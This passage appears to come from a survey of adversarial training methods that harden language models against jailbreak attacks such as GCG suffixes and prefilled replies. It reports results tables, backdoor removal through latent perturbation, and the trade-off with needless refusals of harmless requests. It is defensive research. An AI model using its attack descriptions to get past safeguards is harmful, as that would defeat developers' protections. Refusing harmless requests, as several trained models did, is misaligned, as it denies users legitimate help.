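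Unlike an image budget, the embedding budget covers few if any of the inputs a user could supply. It also can't represent a suffix, because a suffix adds tokens. Robustness within the embedding budget therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to real prompts.

CAT may still help because a successful prompt has to push the model's computation towards the harmful reply, and CAT trains the model to resist small pushes in that direction. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a comparison of only four models, so the evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests.

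Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a proof for a much simpler model. It is a linear transformer, a language model's architecture without most of its non-linear parts, which sees $N$ solved regression examples in its prompt and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker alters the last $M$ examples by up to ρ each. If training allowed changes of up to ε in the embeddings, the error under attack is at most of the order of

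$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4} + \text{a constant}$$

The σ's are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. If the smallest is 1 and the matrix stays fixed, raising ε from 0 to 1 halves the first term, and raising it to 2 cuts the term to a seventeenth of its original value. So training on embeddings can limit the damage from changes to the actual input.

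The theorem gives an upper bound, and the constant doesn't shrink. According to the formula for the trained model, a very large ε with a fixed embedding matrix would shrink the prediction towards zero whatever the examples. An attacker couldn't change the model's answer because it would never vary, much as a chatbot can become safe by refusing everything.

The bound is smaller when the singular values are neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang modified CAT to penalize the spread of those values and called the result ER-CAT. They measured utility as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answers to an older model's.

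| Model | Measure | Original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG success | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | Win rate | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | GCG success | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Win rate | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | GCG success | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | Win rate | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GCG success | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
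| Llama-3.1-8B | Win rate | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |

The penalty may not be responsible for the gains, because ER-CAT also used a weight of 0.1 on the adversarial loss, compared with 0.5 for CAT, and a smaller weight should preserve more utility. Changing the penalty's strength between 0.2 and 1.0 had little consistent effect. It is clearer that both methods reduced utility, since Mistral lost most of its win rate with either one.

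### Perturbing the activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations between a model's layers. The idea is that these activations represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, so training on one perturbation may substitute for training on many different prompts.

Casper and colleagues used a non-targeted version in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). Their attack perturbs the activations to raise the loss on the desired output, without targeting a particular failure. They used it against planted backdoors and kinds of attack absent from training. Xhonneux and colleagues report that it helped text-generation models forget backdoor triggers in some cases.

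Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack targeted. If $f$ is the part of the model before the perturbation and $g$ the part after it, the two versions are

$$\text{non-targeted: } \max_\delta\, \text{loss}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big) \qquad \text{targeted: } \min_\delta\, \text{loss}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \hat y\big)$$

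They perturbed four layers spread through the network, each with its own $\ell_2$ budget, and only at the prompt's token positions. In their tests, the non-targeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

The results below are for Llama-3-8B. Refusal training uses no perturbations when teaching the model to reply safely. The last column shows results for refusal training with both embedding and latent attacks added.

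| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of direct requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Success when another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success when the attacker supplies the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Success of GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
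| Training passes, relative | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The success rates in these results may be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues checked the grader by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the "successful" attacks had failed. The results also don't show how much the latent and embedding attacks each contributed, because the Llama-3 comparison includes no model trained with only one of them. Sheshadri and colleagues did test embedding attacks alone on Llama-2-7B, where adding latent attacks gave the best average robustness.

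Targeted latent training has a clearer advantage against backdoors. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't put it in a training prompt, but can perturb the activations until the model behaves as if the trigger were there. Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on five backdoored models and used a separate model to rate the safety of the replies. For one backdoor, the score with the trigger present was −6.95 originally, −1.27 after ordinary preference training, and 2.78 with latent attacks added. Without the trigger, latent attacks lowered the score slightly, from 4.13 to 3.92.

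They also used the method to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Latent attacks made the removal more complete but not permanent. Retraining on two examples of the removed material recovered 60% of the lost test performance on average, compared with 75% for models trained without latent attacks.

### Mixing discrete and continuous attacks

Embedding and latent attacks start from a fixed list of harmful requests, so training never includes rewordings of those requests. MixAT (Dékány et al., 2025) addresses this by combining changes to the text itself, such as paraphrases, with perturbed embeddings. The attack is again targeted, and the loss has the same towards, away and utility terms as CAT's.

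Hu and colleagues argue that such methods still leave a distribution gap. In their view, the error in adversarial training has two sources. The attack may miss the worst change near a training prompt, and the training prompts may be a poor sample of what people write. Research has concentrated on the first, but models that resist elaborate optimised prompts can still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense.

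Hu and colleagues' method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to write prompts that could plausibly have led to a given harmful reply. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 that worked best on the model in training, and ran CAT on the resulting 1,600 prompts. They removed the embedding budget and limited the attack only by its number of steps.

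The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B. The "diffusion prompts" attack writes prompts with a diffusion model, and "any attack" counts a request as broken if at least one of five attacks succeeds. XSTest measures how often a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Training | GCG | Random variations | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
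| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent, targeted | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

DAT cut the "any attack" rate by more than half compared with MixAT, with a similar result on Qwen2.5-14B (18% against 75%). But the attack on which the methods differ generates its prompts in the same way as DAT's training data. The test requests came from a different collection, so DAT didn't simply memorise its prompts, but it was trained against this kind of attack and the other methods weren't. Translated or past-tense requests would be a fairer check on the distribution gap, but the main tests don't include them.

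Training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, rather than the 16 least effective, raised the share of diffusion attacks the model resisted from 39% to 78%, at equal helpfulness. Training on a single good prompt per behaviour gave 46%, so more training data can't explain the whole gain.

All the adversarially trained models in the table are more robust but needlessly refuse more requests. The model with targeted latent training answered 44.4% of XSTest requests, down from 66.0% for the original model, although Sheshadri and colleagues had found that it answered nearly all the harmless requests in their own test. On Qwen, DAT lowered the share of XSTest requests answered from 74.8% to 46.4%, and MixAT lowered it to 38.8%.

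### Giving hard examples more weight

CAT averages the adversarial loss over all requests, so a few that remain easy to attack have little influence. WARDEN, which Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) present in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leaves the attack unchanged and replaces the average with

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \lambda r + (\lambda+\kappa)\,\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\,L/(\lambda+\kappa)}\right]$$

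Here $L$ is the adversarial loss on one request, $r$ limits how far the weights may depart from being equal, and κ keeps the calculation stable. Each request gets a weight proportional to $e^{L/(\lambda+\kappa)}$. For two requests with losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88% of the weight when λ + κ is 1 and 55% when it is 10. Giving harder requests more weight is the opposite of the probabilistic training described earlier, which gave hard images less weight.

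The table below shows success rates averaged over four attacks on 40 requests. The last two columns show the share of 40 harmless commands that the model answered. The table uses the WARDEN version that recalculates λ at each step, except in the rows marked "learned", where λ is trained along with the model.

| Model and base method | Attack success, base | With WARDEN | Harmless answered, base | With WARDEN |
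|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT, learned | 6.3% | 0% | 100% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT, learned | 3.1% | 1.3% | 90% | 100% |

The Mistral result is the strongest, because attack success more than halved with almost no extra refusals. On Zephyr, the CAPO model stopped answering about half of the harmless commands, which would make it useless for many purposes. Its MMLU score fell by less than two points, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the refusals.

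Small differences in the table mean little because, with 40 requests, a single request changes an attack's success rate by 2.5 percentage points. Retraining a model with the same method can also change the results as much as switching methods. GCG succeeded 2.5% of the time against the published CAT version of Llama-3-8B, but 22.5% against the version that Zhang and colleagues trained with the public code.

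### Cheaper latent training

Even continuous attacks need repeated passes through a large model. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation for both the attack and the weight update. They copy the model, remove the quarter of the copy's feed-forward neurons that matter least to the loss, and craft latent perturbations on what remains. They then freeze the full model and train only a small low-rank correction to its activations, which can change them in only a few directions.

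The experiments test the method on language models that classify text instead of generating replies. The main results come from classifying film reviews as positive or negative, so each input again has one correct label.

| Model | GCG success, full latent training | GCG success, low-rank | Saving in computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10% | 26% | 41% |
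| Pythia-1.4B | 14% | 33% | 31% |

The average saving was 29.6%, but it was smallest for the largest model. The method trains at most 0.02% as many weights as the full model has, which cut peak memory by 57% to 74%. This reduction matters more to a developer whose processor doesn't have enough memory for full latent training. The loss of robustness can be larger under other attacks. On Qwen, random suffixes succeeded 38% of the time after this method, compared with 6% after full latent training.

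On Pythia, correcting only the last token let GCG succeed 61% of the time, while correcting the last 20 tokens reduced this to 26%. Correcting more tokens helps because the model's attention mechanism carries information from earlier altered tokens to the last one. Crafting the attacks on the smaller copy raised the rate to 33%. When He and colleagues removed half the neurons instead of a quarter, GCG succeeded 89% of the time, so the perturbations from the smaller copy no longer prepared the full model for real attacks.
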